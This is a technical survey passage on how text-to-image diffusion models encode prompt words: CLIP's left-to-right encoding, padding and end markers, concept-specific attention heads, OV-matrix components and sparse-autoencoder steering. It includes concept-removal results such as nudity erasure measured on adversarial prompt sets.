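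$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. For "bald", the sums run over positions 0, 1 and 2. Their terms are the same for both prompts, so $a_2$ is too.

3. The encoder adds $a_2$ to the vector at position 2 and applies the small network that transforms each position separately. Neither operation uses position 3. The vectors at positions 0 to 2 therefore still match after the first layer.

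4. The second layer starts from matching vectors, so the same argument applies to it, and to every layer up to the twelfth.

All 768 numbers in the contextual encoding of "bald" are therefore the same in "a bald man" and "a bald eagle". The same is true of "a photo of a bald man" and "a photo of a bald eagle". But "bald" can have a different encoding in "the man is bald", where it has a different position and comes after "man".

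In cross-attention, "bald" then has the same key and value in both prompts. With the same seed, the image regions also start with the same queries, because the text has not affected them yet. The first cross-attention layer therefore computes the same scores for "bald" in both prompts. The attention weights on "bald" can differ, but only because they also depend on the scores of the later tokens, which are different. After that layer the image regions differ, so the network can use the same vector for "bald" in different ways. The feathers on the eagle's head must come from "eagle", from the markers and padding after it, or from the developing image once those tokens have influenced it.

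White and Cotterell's results happen to include a test of this. "A crane", "a crane by the ocean" and "a crane surrounded by nature" all give "crane" the same encoding. Out of 30 unedited images for each prompt, 24, 19 and 9 showed only the bird, and 4, 9 and 16 showed only the machine. Surprisingly, "nature" favoured the machine, but the vector at "crane" can't be responsible for the change. Likewise, in He and colleagues' example, the encoding of "lawyer" is the same whether the lawyer "is working" or "is laughing", so it can't explain why only the first prompt produced women.

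Ethan Smith makes a similar point about "A bat flew through the air" in an online note comparing CLIP with T5. Because "bat" comes before the words that clarify its meaning, its vector remains ambiguous. He suggests that the denoising network therefore comes to depend on later tokens, especially the end-of-text token.

### Encoders that read in both directions

T5 has no such mask, so none of this applies to it. Suppose that in "a bald man", the attention scores at the position of "bald" are 0 for "a", 2 for "bald" and 3 for "man". "Man" then receives $e^3/(e^0+e^2+e^3)$, or 71% of the weight. If "eagle" replaces "man" and has a score of 1, it receives 24%. These scores are invented, but the two nouns will generally add different amounts of different values, so T5 can encode "bald" differently in each phrase. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5 together, so it has two encodings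 of "bald" that are unaffected by the next word and one that can change with it.

The direction in which the encoder reads text may also affect image quality. *DiT-Air* (2025) compares two versions of a CLIP encoder, one that reads left to right and one that reads both ways. They did about equally well at standard classification and retrieval tasks, but image generators followed prompts better and produced better images with the two-way version. That version also summarised each caption by averaging over all positions instead of using the last one, so the improvement might have come partly from the averaging, which trains every position directly.

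### Keeping one position and blanking the rest

Kaplan and colleagues tested how much of a word's meaning is at its own position. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors $h_i$ at a chosen set of positions $S$, and replaced all the others with vectors $p_i$ from a prompt made only of padding:

$$\tilde t_i=\begin{cases}h_i & \text{if } i\in S\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then generated images from the result, using 1,053 prompts with five seeds each. They studied lexical items, their term for single words or fixed expressions such as "golden gate bridge", and used another AI model to check whether each item was visible in the images.

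In FLUX-schnell, a version of Flux that relies mainly on T5, 89% of items had at least one token that could produce the whole item by itself. The tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. In items with several tokens, about half of the tokens couldn't produce the item by themselves. When those tokens were blanked across 339 prompts, the share of images that matched the prompt rose from 83.5% to 87.0%.

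CLIP gave a very different result. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, no single token was enough to produce a picture of the item in 55% of cases. For example, none of the pictures generated from individual tokens of "skateboard" clearly showed a skateboard. When a single token was enough, it was usually the item's last, such as "square" in "times square", which fits the left-to-right order in which CLIP processes text. If "bald eagle" followed this pattern, the bird would appear in the picture generated from "eagle" but not in the one from "bald".

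*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) also points to the last token of the subject. It uses causal tracing, which damages a prompt's representation and then restores one part at a time. Restoring the encoder's first self-attention layer at that token brought back the image described by the caption in most cases, but restoring the fourth or fifth layer didn't. The restored vector can still affect later positions through the remaining layers, so the result doesn't show that the final encoding at that token is enough by itself, the claim Kaplan and colleagues tested.

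Kaplan and colleagues' method can also underestimate what a CLIP token holds. It replaces the end marker with one from an empty prompt, which may make the image less specific. They acknowledge that this probably makes the method less effective for CLIP.

As with the Diffusion Lens, a failed picture doesn't prove that the meaning is missing from the encoding, even with T5. When no single token was enough to produce an item, the full prompt's image also lacked it in 88% of cases. Kaplan and colleagues used T5's decoder to turn the encodings of such items into descriptions, and 67% of the descriptions were accurate. The decoder described "tuba" as a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece, though the image generator couldn't draw one. So in most of these cases, the fault probably lies in the denoising network.

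### The markers at the start and end

With CLIP, the end marker contains much of the information missing from the words. When Kaplan and colleagues kept only this position in SDXL-Turbo, 62% of the images matched the prompt, compared with 73% for the full prompt. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Stable Diffusion 2, where the CLIP similarity between image and prompt was 0.31 with the end marker alone and 0.33 with the full prompt. That score may favour the end marker, because CLIP was trained to match this position with images. The main finding doesn't depend on the score, because Kaplan and colleagues used a different kind of judge.

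CLIP's training explains why the end marker holds so much information. *Magnet* (2024) points out that CLIP compares captions with images using only the end marker, with no supervision of individual words. The vector at "bald" therefore only has to help produce a good end marker, and nothing in the training requires it to represent baldness in a form that an image generator can use.

A word's information can therefore reach the image by several routes. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that blanking one position at a time in Stable Diffusion usually left the overall content the same. If "bald" were blanked and the man still came out bald, the word could have acted through "man" or the end marker, which both come later. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) describes a similar effect in "a cat and a dog", where information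 about the cat mixes into the encoding of "dog".

The exception was the start marker. The image failed without it, even though it carries none of the prompt's meaning. The marker comes before every word, so its encoding is the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that the denoising network came to rely on it in training because it never changes.

Yu and colleagues also swapped single positions between prompts. Replacing only the vector at "dog" with the one at "cat" from a matching prompt changed the animal and kept the background. This seems to conflict with the large role of the end marker, which still came from the dog prompt. But the end marker may be able to produce an image by itself and still have less influence than a word's own position when the two carry conflicting information. Yu and colleagues illustrate the swap with example images, so it's hard to tell how often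 the word's vector overrides the end marker.

### Padding

Most of the 77 positions in a short prompt are padding. Toker, Galil and colleagues tested whether the padding matters by writing 500 prompts and generating ten images from each under several conditions. In one condition they kept the prompt's encodings but replaced the padding with padding from an empty prompt, and in another they replaced the prompt's encodings but kept the padding. The table shows how far each set of images differed from normal ones, using KID, a measure similar to FID (lower means more alike).

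| Model | Text encoder while the image generator trained | Only the prompt kept | Only the padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | fixed | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | fixed | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | fixed | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained as well | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted as well | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In two models, the text encoder was trained together with the image generator and encoded meaning in the padding. These were LDM, the earlier model by Rombach and colleagues from which Stable Diffusion developed, and LLaMA-UNet, which combines a language model with a U-Net. In the models with a fixed encoder, including SDXL, the padding that came out of the encoder made almost no difference.

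Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. When they replaced one prompt's padding with another's, the style of the image changed. *Magnet* also reports that the end marker and the padding significantly affect attributes such as colour. The findings are compatible if the padding mostly repeats what the words already supply. Replacing it with neutral padding would then remove nothing important, while replacing it with padding from a different prompt would add something new. The studies may also have differed in whether they counted the end marker as padding.

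In models with joint attention, padding can affect the image even when it starts out with no information about the prompt. Toker, Galil and colleagues tested this in FLUX by replacing the prompt's positions before every attention block at every denoising step, so only the padding could carry information from the prompt. The resulting images scored 0.22 for similarity to the prompt, compared with 0.33 for normal images and 0.10 for images from an empty prompt. So the image generator had added some information about the prompt to the padding during denoising.

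One of their examples suggests this could matter for adjectives. The prompt asked for a "cozy living room" where a raccoon was asleep on the couch. The padding alone produced a cosy picture that didn't match the rest of the prompt, while the prompt's own positions produced one that matched the description but wasn't cosy. If "bald" behaved like "cozy", a search of its own position in such a model would miss part of its effect. But "bald" may behave differently, because it describes one man's head rather than the mood of a whole room.

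### Words that change one another

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how often one item's encoding contains another item. They generated two images of each item, one from its encoding in the full prompt and one from the item encoded alone. If something else from the prompt appeared only in the first image, they counted it as information flow. This happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs in FLUX-schnell. The other item came before the affected one about as often as after it, as expected from an encoder that processes text in both directions. The rate was 17.45% in SANA, whose encoder processes text from left to right.

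These rates are approximate. People checked a sample of the automatic judgements for this test and found 81% correct, so the error rate was higher than the rate of flow. The test also detects only information that shows up in a picture. The token "dog" from "a green dog" produced no green, whereas Liu and colleagues' probe could often tell a car's colour from the attention map of "car".

Information from other words in a prompt can give a word the wrong sense. In "a pool by a table", FLUX's encoding of "pool" produced a pool table. With "chair" instead of "table", it produced a swimming pool. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which the intended sense was clear to people but the model got it wrong, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93% of them, the wrong sense was already present in the ambiguous word's encoding, and it disappeared when they encoded the word with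 only its own modifiers ("bats fly").

They then put the cleaner encoding back into the full prompt. The share of prompts with the wrong sense fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev, a related model. This is strong evidence that the item's encoding caused most of these errors, because the researchers predicted the change and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also used this technique to choose between the senses of words like "crane", and the image matched the chosen sense 95% of the time.

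The explanation can't carry over unchanged to Stable Diffusion 1.x, because "bats" comes before "baseball stadium" there and its encoding can't draw on the later phrase. If the model still drew baseball bats, the cause would have to be the word's usual associations, the encoding at a later position or the denoising network. Fixing the same mistake can therefore require different changes in different models.

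### What a picture of one token can show

The left-to-right rule limits what pictures of "bald" can show in version 1.x. Suppose someone applied Kaplan and colleagues' method to "a bald man" and "a bald eagle", keeping only the position of "bald" and using the same seed. The vector at that position would be the same for both prompts, as would the blank vectors everywhere else, so the two pictures would be identical. They couldn't be used to explain why the eagle's head has feathers and the man's has bare skin.

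With T5 the two pictures could differ, and the one from "a bald eagle" might even show an eagle. It would show what the encoder had stored at the position of "bald", and only part of that would come from the word itself. It still wouldn't show what the position does in normal use, when the other positions aren't blank and can reinforce or override it.

Swapping vectors between two matched prompts would come closer to an answer. A researcher could exchange only the adjective vectors of "a bald man" and "a blond man" and count how often the men gain or lose hair over many seeds. They could then repeat the test separately with the vectors at "man", the end markers and the padding. If most of the baldness moved with the end marker, a picture generated from the vector at "bald" would explain the word poorly, even if it showed a convincing bald head.

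## Which attention heads respond to a concept

*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes an image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". The image shows two kinds of mouse on the desk, an animal and a computer mouse. A map for "mouse" that combines all the attention heads highlights both. A map from the 30 heads most closely related to animals highlights only the animal, and a map from the 30 heads most closely related to electronics highlights only the computer mouse.

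Summed attention maps such as DAAM's hide this difference. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 128 cross-attention heads, eight in each of 16 layers. They all receive the same contextual encoding of "mouse", so in this image a single vector matched the animal in some heads and the device in others. A word's effect may therefore depend on both its vector and which heads respond to it.

### Scoring every head for a concept

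The method for finding these heads comes from earlier work by the same group. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, give each concept a head relevance vector, a list of 128 numbers with one score per head. They used GPT-4o to draw up 34 concepts, such as animals, colour, material and weather conditions, and ten words for each. They then generated 2,100 images in 50 steps each. At every step, they picked one word at random for each concept and tested the 34 words in every head:

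1. The text encoder processes each word by itself, and the head turns the vector at the word's position into a key $k_n$.

2. The method compares these keys with the queries $q_r$ of the $R$ image regions. The image has its own prompt, which needn't mention any of the words. The softmax runs over the 34 words, and the method averages each word's weight over all regions:

$$s_n=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{e^{q_r\cdot k_n/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m=1}^{34}e^{q_r\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

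3. The concept with the highest average gets one point for that head.

This makes 105,000 points per head. Finally, the method rescales each concept's points so that its 128 scores average one.

Park and colleagues count points rather than add up the weights, because heads with large scores would have dominated the sum. Before the softmax, the average size of the scores was 8.1 times as large in one head as in another.

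An invented example with four heads, three concepts and ten rounds shows what the rescaling does:

| Concept | Points for heads 1 to 4 | Total | Scores for heads 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8, 6, 5, 1 | 20 | 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.2 |
| Animals | 2, 4, 3, 7 | 16 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.75, 1.75 |
| Hair | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

A high score means that a head responds to a concept more than other heads do, though it may respond mostly to something else. For example, head 3 has a score of 2 for hair and only 1 for colour, although colour ranked first in that head more often.

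The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. None of the 340 words describes the hair on a person's head. The closest concepts to "bald" are people ("man", "elderly person") and facial features ("chin", "forehead"). Someone would have to add a concept for hair, which is possible because the other vectors hardly changed when Park and colleagues added tableware as a 35th concept.

Averaging over regions could be a greater obstacle. Suppose a head gives "bald" a weight of 0.9 at the scalp, which covers 5% of the picture, and 0.02 elsewhere. The average is 0.064, so a landscape word with a weight of 0.1 everywhere would get the point, even though the head clearly picks out the scalp.

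When Park and colleagues computed a separate vector of scores for each of the 50 steps, the vectors grouped by concept and barely differed between steps. Xiao and Legrady found that attention maps shift a great deal in the early steps, so a head can change where it attends while still responding to the same concepts.

The group's 2026 paper tested whether selected heads give better heat maps. It used 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with reference outlines drawn by another model. These are the results at a threshold of 0.4:

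| Heads in the map | mIoU |
|---|---|
| 20 most relevant to animals | 70.0 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.7 |
| 40 most relevant | 74.1 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 75.4 |
| 30 least relevant | 61.7 |

Thirty heads did slightly better than all 128, but 20 or 40 did worse. Park and colleagues chose 30 after comparing the three numbers on the same pictures, so the small lead over DAAM might not hold for other pictures. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger. Even so, the map from the least relevant heads covered the animals fairly well, so "animals" isn't confined to a few heads.

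### Weakening the heads in order

Park and colleagues tested whether the heads affect the picture, since better outlines don't show this. They multiplied a head's attention weights by −2 for every word in the prompt and left the markers unchanged. They weakened one head after another, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. If the scores are right, the concept should disappear sooner in the first order.

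In one example for material, the copper disappeared once the researchers gave the 11 most relevant heads negative weights. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71 heads. "Copper" wasn't one of the ten material words used to score the heads, so the scores carried over to a new word.

They also measured this effect by using CLIP to score how similar the images were to the concept's word in the prompt. Each order gives a curve, and the area between the two curves shows how much sooner the concept fades when the most relevant heads go first. For comparison, they ran three random orders of the heads forwards and backwards. The expected area between those curves is zero, because the heads at one end of a random order should matter no more than those at the other.

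| Concept | Area, heads ordered by score | Areas, three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94, 5.85, 1.68 |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 4.29, 0.14, −3.61 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48, 8.38, 2.99 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −1.81, −1.89, 2.20 |
| Colour | 7.33 | −1.83, −3.39, 5.33 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02, 0.19, −2.91 |
| Average | 10.12 | 0.62 (mean of all three) |

Ordering the heads by score worked better than all three random orders for every concept, which is good evidence that the scores capture something the model uses. But one random order did almost as well for material, and another did for colour. Three random orders are too few to show how often a random order would do this well.

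Multiplying an attention head by −2 reverses and doubles its contribution, whereas multiplying by 0 would only remove it. In the worked example of cross-attention at the start, "bald" contributed (2.66, −1.33) to a region at the top of the man's head, and a factor of −2 turns this into (−5.32, 2.66). Park and colleagues report that weakening works well with factors below 0 and that factors above 1 change little. Reversing the 11 heads can therefore remove copper, but they may not be its main source in normal use.

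The curves also track only the concept under test, so they wouldn't show whether the bowl lost its shape along with its copper. Park and colleagues ran a better check on SDXL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads. They used the prompt "a plastic car melting" and added a concept for physical and chemical processes. When they weakened the heads for processes first, the melting disappeared while the car remained. Weakening the heads for vehicles first did the opposite. The two sets of heads therefore had different effects in this example, but the separation wasn't complete, because weakening the heads for processes also changed the plastic early on.

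The method failed for facial expressions. SDXL drew the expressions correctly, but the two orders made no meaningful difference. Park and colleagues suggest that their ten words, such as "happy" and "disgusted", were too broad. Averaging over regions may also have contributed, since an expression takes up little of most pictures. Baldness also takes up little of most pictures, so the method could fail for it in the same way.

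### Correcting misread words

If different heads carry different senses of a word, changing their balance should change the sense that appears. For "A vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew the plant. Park and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the weights for "lavender" in head $h$ by

$$r_h=2\,v_{\text{desired},h}-v_{\text{undesired},h}$$

where the $v$ are the head's scores for colour (desired) and plants (undesired). With invented scores of 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants, a head gets a factor of 5.5. With the scores the other way round, it gets −2. The factors still average one across all the heads, because each set of scores does.

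They tried this on ten prompts that the model often misread, with ten seeds each. According to 36 online raters, the model misread the prompt in 63.0% of images before the change and 15.9% after it. The word's vector stayed the same, whereas White and Cotterell had to edit the vector to change the sense. The encoding of "lavender" therefore seems to contain enough information for the model to draw either the colour or the plant.

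However, a person has to name the word, the sense they want and the sense they don't. The raters compared the new images only with the unmodified model's, not with images made by applying equally large factors to other heads, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on the particular scores. For "A single rusted nut", the method removed the food but didn't produce the hardware. In SDXL, it removed the roses from images of "A rose-colored vase" but tended to turn most of the picture rose-coloured. Park and colleagues suspect that some factors become too large when there are 1,300 heads.

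### What a head writes into the image

Head relevance vectors depend only on queries and keys, not values. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) studies the values.

In each head, a value matrix $W_V$ first converts a token's contextual encoding $c$ into a shorter vector. An output matrix $W_O$ then converts the result into a change to the image region's vector. With $c$ written as a row, the two steps reduce to one multiplication:

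$$c\,W_V W_O=c\,W_{OV}$$

$W_{OV}$ is the same for every prompt, seed and denoising step, so researchers can analyse it without generating an image.

Bae and colleagues split the matrix with singular value decomposition, the technique that White and Cotterell had applied to the encodings of ambiguous words:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T},\qquad c\,W_{OV}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(c\cdot u_i)\,v_i^{T}$$

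Each component $i$ measures how far the encoding points in the direction $u_i$, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the image in the direction $v_i$. The directions $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$.

Here is an invented matrix with two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\8&-3\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

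To find the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues encode a plain prompt, such as "a mountain", and one with the concept added, such as "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average each prompt's encodings over all positions and measure how much the output of each component changes:

$$\Delta_i=\sigma_i\,(\bar c_{\text{concept}}\cdot u_i-\bar c_{\text{base}}\cdot u_i)$$

Suppose the average encoding is (1, 1) for "a man" and (3, 0) for "a bald man". The difference is (2, −1), which gives $\Delta_1=10\times0.4=4$ and $\Delta_2=5\times2.2=11$. The second component changes more, so the method would pick it for baldness and set its strength to zero.

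| Prompt | Average encoding | Output, full matrix | Output, second component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | (1, 1) | (14, 1) | (14, 0) |
| a bald man | (3, 0) | (18, 12) | (18, 0) |
| Difference | (2, −1) | (4, 11) | (4, 0) |

Most of the difference between the prompts disappears, but a 4 remains, so some baldness might still get through. The output for "a man" also changes, even though that prompt never mentioned baldness, because removing a component affects every prompt whose encoding points partly in its direction.

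The method averages over positions, so it finds components for a phrase rather than for a single token. For "a bald man", the difference would include changes at "man" and at the end marker. Averaging suits CLIP, which spreads a word's information over later positions, but the method can't show how much of the difference comes from "bald" itself.

### Setting a concept's components to zero

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, Bae and colleagues ranked the components of all 195 heads together and removed the top-ranked ones. Removing 15% to 20% of the components eliminated nudity, their main test case, and left clothed figures or empty scenes. The empty scenes lost the person as well as the nudity, although the researchers write that all other visual attributes survived. Removing more than 30% could reduce image quality.

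They also did the reverse and kept only a concept's components. The images for Van Gogh showed patterns like his but no scene, those for neon light showed glowing outlines, and those for nudity showed whole human figures. A style therefore seems easier to separate from the rest of the picture than a feature of the body, so baldness may be hard to isolate.

Two of their other checks are weaker than they look. Before the removal, the heads' outputs formed separate clusters for prompts with and without the concept, and afterwards the clusters overlapped. Removing the components that differed most makes this overlap almost automatic, as in the last column of the invented table. They also projected the difference between nude and plain prompts onto the chosen components in two heads and found that the closest vocabulary entries included "nude", "naked" and "topless". But that difference came from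 prompts about nudity, so other components might have given similar words.

The strongest evidence comes from prompts designed to make the model produce nudity. Bae and colleagues removed the top 20% of components from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted nude images with an automatic detector. The rate fell from 25.0% to 4.2% on a prompt set called I2P, and from 97.9% to 41.1% on the hardest set. With SLD-Strong, an existing method that steers each image away from unsafe content during generation, the rates were 2.3% and 19.0%. So the components contribute to nudity, but the model can still produce it without them.

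Both $W_{OV}$ and the attention weights are involved in translating meaning into visual features. Liu and colleagues' probe could predict a colour from attention weights alone, and Park and colleagues changed which sense of a word appeared by rescaling those weights. Bae and colleagues, however, attribute the translation entirely to $W_{OV}$ and treat the attention weights as deciding only where the features go.

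### Shared heads and damage to other content

Components overlap less between concepts than whole heads do. Bae and colleagues compared the top 10% of components for several concepts and found mostly small overlaps, though Van Gogh and Monet shared more, so removing one painter's style would probably weaken the other's.

*Where and How to Perturb* (2025) steers generation with one attention head at a time and examines what changes, without starting from a list of concepts. Some heads strengthened darkness, geometry, shadow or colour, and combining heads combined their effects. But single heads revealed interpretable concepts only "occasionally". Head relevance vectors always assign a head to the best match on a list, which can make the heads look more orderly than they are. Methods that learn features without naming concepts in advance avoid this problem.

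To check for damage, Bae and colleagues generated images from 1,000 ordinary COCO captions and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the captions. Their method was competitive with the others at removing nudity while keeping this score high. However, an average over random captions would barely change if the method damaged closely related content, such as swimmers or sculptures. After removing components for "bald", researchers would need to test prompts like "a man with a shaved beard" and "an elderly man" directly.

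Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly, and Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked for the heads responsible. They scored each head by how much its attention map changes when the model receives the prompt instead of an empty one. In each of the first four cross-attention layers, they then suppressed the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three at random. The work on concepts mostly lacks such comparisons.

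Suppressing the top three heads reduced copying the most, and suppressing the bottom three had almost no effect. Suppressing random heads had a moderate effect, which Lian and colleagues attributed to the random groups occasionally including a high-scoring head. In a layer with eight heads, however, a random three would include at least one of the top three 82% of the time. All three groups were the same size, so damage to the network alone can't explain the difference between them.

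Lian and colleagues then removed only the part of each selected head's output that the prompt had caused. They measured copying by similarity to the training image, and the match with the prompt by CLIP score. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing this part in the first four layers lowered the similarity from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.259. Extending the removal to all 16 layers lowered the similarity only a little further, to 0.069, but the CLIP score fell by about twice as much as before, to 0.174.

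## Finding a concept's features with sparse autoencoders

Park and colleagues could find attention heads only for the concepts on their list, which had no word for the hair on a person's head. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, doesn't need such a list. It learns to express each vector of that activity as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a learned set of several thousand. People or other models then name each feature by looking at what it responds to.

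The method comes from research on language models. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, explain the idea behind it, superposition. Vectors of 1,280 numbers can point in at most 1,280 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but in far more that are almost at right angles. By giving each concept a direction, a network can therefore store more concepts than the vector has numbers, as long as only a few are active at a time. Each number then contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret by itself.

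### How a k-sparse autoencoder works

Most of this research uses the k-sparse autoencoder, which describes any vector with at most $k$ features. Its encoder and decoder compute

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is the original vector and $b$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $z_i$ by the feature's direction $f_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results.

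Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ small. Some features would never reach the top $k$ and so would never improve, so a second, smaller loss term trains these "dead" features to reproduce what the active ones miss. Neither term refers to words, objects or anything else a person would recognise.

In this invented example, $x$ is (4, 1, 2), the offset is zero and $k$ is 2. The autoencoder has four features for the three numbers in $x$, and each row of the encoder equals the direction of its feature.

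| Feature | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bare scalp | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| beard | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| studio light | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| long hair | (−1, 0, 0) | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (4, 0, 2), so the beard is missing. The squared error is only 1, compared with a squared length of 21 for the original vector, so this would count as a good result in training. The feature names are also invented, since a real autoencoder only numbers its features.

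### Turning a feature up or down

To steer an image, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity during generation:

$$x'=x+\beta f_i$$

With $\beta$ = 3, turning up "bare scalp" changes (4, 1, 2) to (7, 1, 2). With $\beta$ = −4, the edit gives (0, 1, 2). The edit starts from the original vector, not the reconstruction, so it keeps the beard that the autoencoder missed. But turning up "long hair" by 4 also gives (0, 1, 2), so the model would draw the same man. A successful edit can therefore show that a direction matters without showing which name fits it.

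Guidance complicates steering inside the denoising network, because the model makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it. When Surkov and colleagues strengthened a feature for tiger texture in SDXL during both predictions, no tiger texture appeared, probably because guidance amplifies only the difference between the two predictions. At a guidance scale of 7.5, shifting both predictions by $\delta$ leaves that difference unchanged and shifts the guided result by only $\delta$. Shifting only the prompted prediction by $\delta$ shifts the result by $7.5\,\delta$. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature to the prompted prediction and subtracting it from the other, which gives a shift of $-\delta+7.5\,(\delta+\delta)=14\,\delta$.

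### Features of the text encoder

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They treated each token's vector as a separate data point, so the autoencoder can be used to find which features a single word activates. For example, someone could encode "a photo of a bald man", pass the vector at "bald" through the autoencoder, and list the features with a score above zero. "A photo of a bald eagle" would give the same list, because this encoder produces the same vector at "bald" for both prompts.

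To name the features, Olson and colleagues first recorded which words in COCO captions activated each one. They kept the features that responded to nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about a tenth of the total. They then generated images with and without each feature turned up and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can describe images, list keywords for the differences. The most distinctive keyword became the feature's label, such as "desert", "neon", "blonde hair" or "elderly".

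These labels describe what a feature does to pictures, which may not match the words that activate it. If turning up a feature that responds to "bald" mainly made faces look older, its label would be "elderly".

Olson and colleagues checked the labels with CLIP on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes. Steered images had a similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the label added and 0.216 to the prompt alone. The difference is statistically reliable but smaller than the drop in similarity to the original prompt, which was 0.264 before steering. They gave no score for unsteered images against the prompt with the label, so adding the word might raise the similarity even without steering. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, steering was much harder and many features had no recognisable meaning.

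Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, avoid naming individual features. The user describes a concept $C$ in words, and the method adds the features of that description to the prompt's vectors:

$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

Here ENC is the encoder and $x_C$ is the text encoder's output for the description. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. Their main test was removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with $\lambda$ set to −0.5 or −0.7 and a description that included "naked" and "topless". An automatic detector counted the images that still contained nudity. The autoencoder had 3,072 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, and they trained it on the tenth of the text encoder's twelve layers.

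| Method | I2P prompts | Average of four adversarial prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 17.8% | 87.1% |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.75% |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% |

A negative prompt, the simplest of these methods, replaces the generic prediction in the guidance formula with a prediction for the unwanted content. TraSCE is a more elaborate version of the same idea. I2P has 4,703 prompts, so the difference is between about 35 images for a negative prompt and 17 for the autoencoder, which Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained on those prompts. The autoencoder's advantage is much clearer on the adversarial prompts, which weren't in its training data. The steering did little harm to ordinary images, whose CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8.

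It's less clear that the sparse features are responsible for this success. Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off the TopK rule when they steer, because it discards information needed for good removal and good images. Every feature with a positive score then contributes, possibly many more than 32. They also work out that if the autoencoder were linear, their formula would nearly reduce to adding $\lambda x_C$, the description's own encoding. In their comparison, adding this encoding directly left some nudity or made the pictures worse, but they show this only in example images and give no rates.

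The choice of layer mattered more for some concepts than for others. When the researchers removed nudity, it appeared in fewer than 4% of the I2P images with any of the five layers they tested. When they removed violence from a different set of prompts, 44% of the images remained violent with layers 10 and 12, and more than 80% with layers 4, 6 and 8. Strong steering could also cause unintended changes. For instance, adding "winter" to a picture of a tree altered the style of the bench beside it.

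### Features of the denoising network

Kim and Ghadiyaram note that earlier studies of diffusion models, including their own *Revelio*, interpreted features by manual inspection or visualisation. *Revelio* looked at visual features inside the denoising network, where each vector belongs to a region of the image instead of a word. An autoencoder applied to these vectors can't directly list the features of "bald", but it can show which features are active at the top of a man's head, and researchers can then check whether those features depend on the word.

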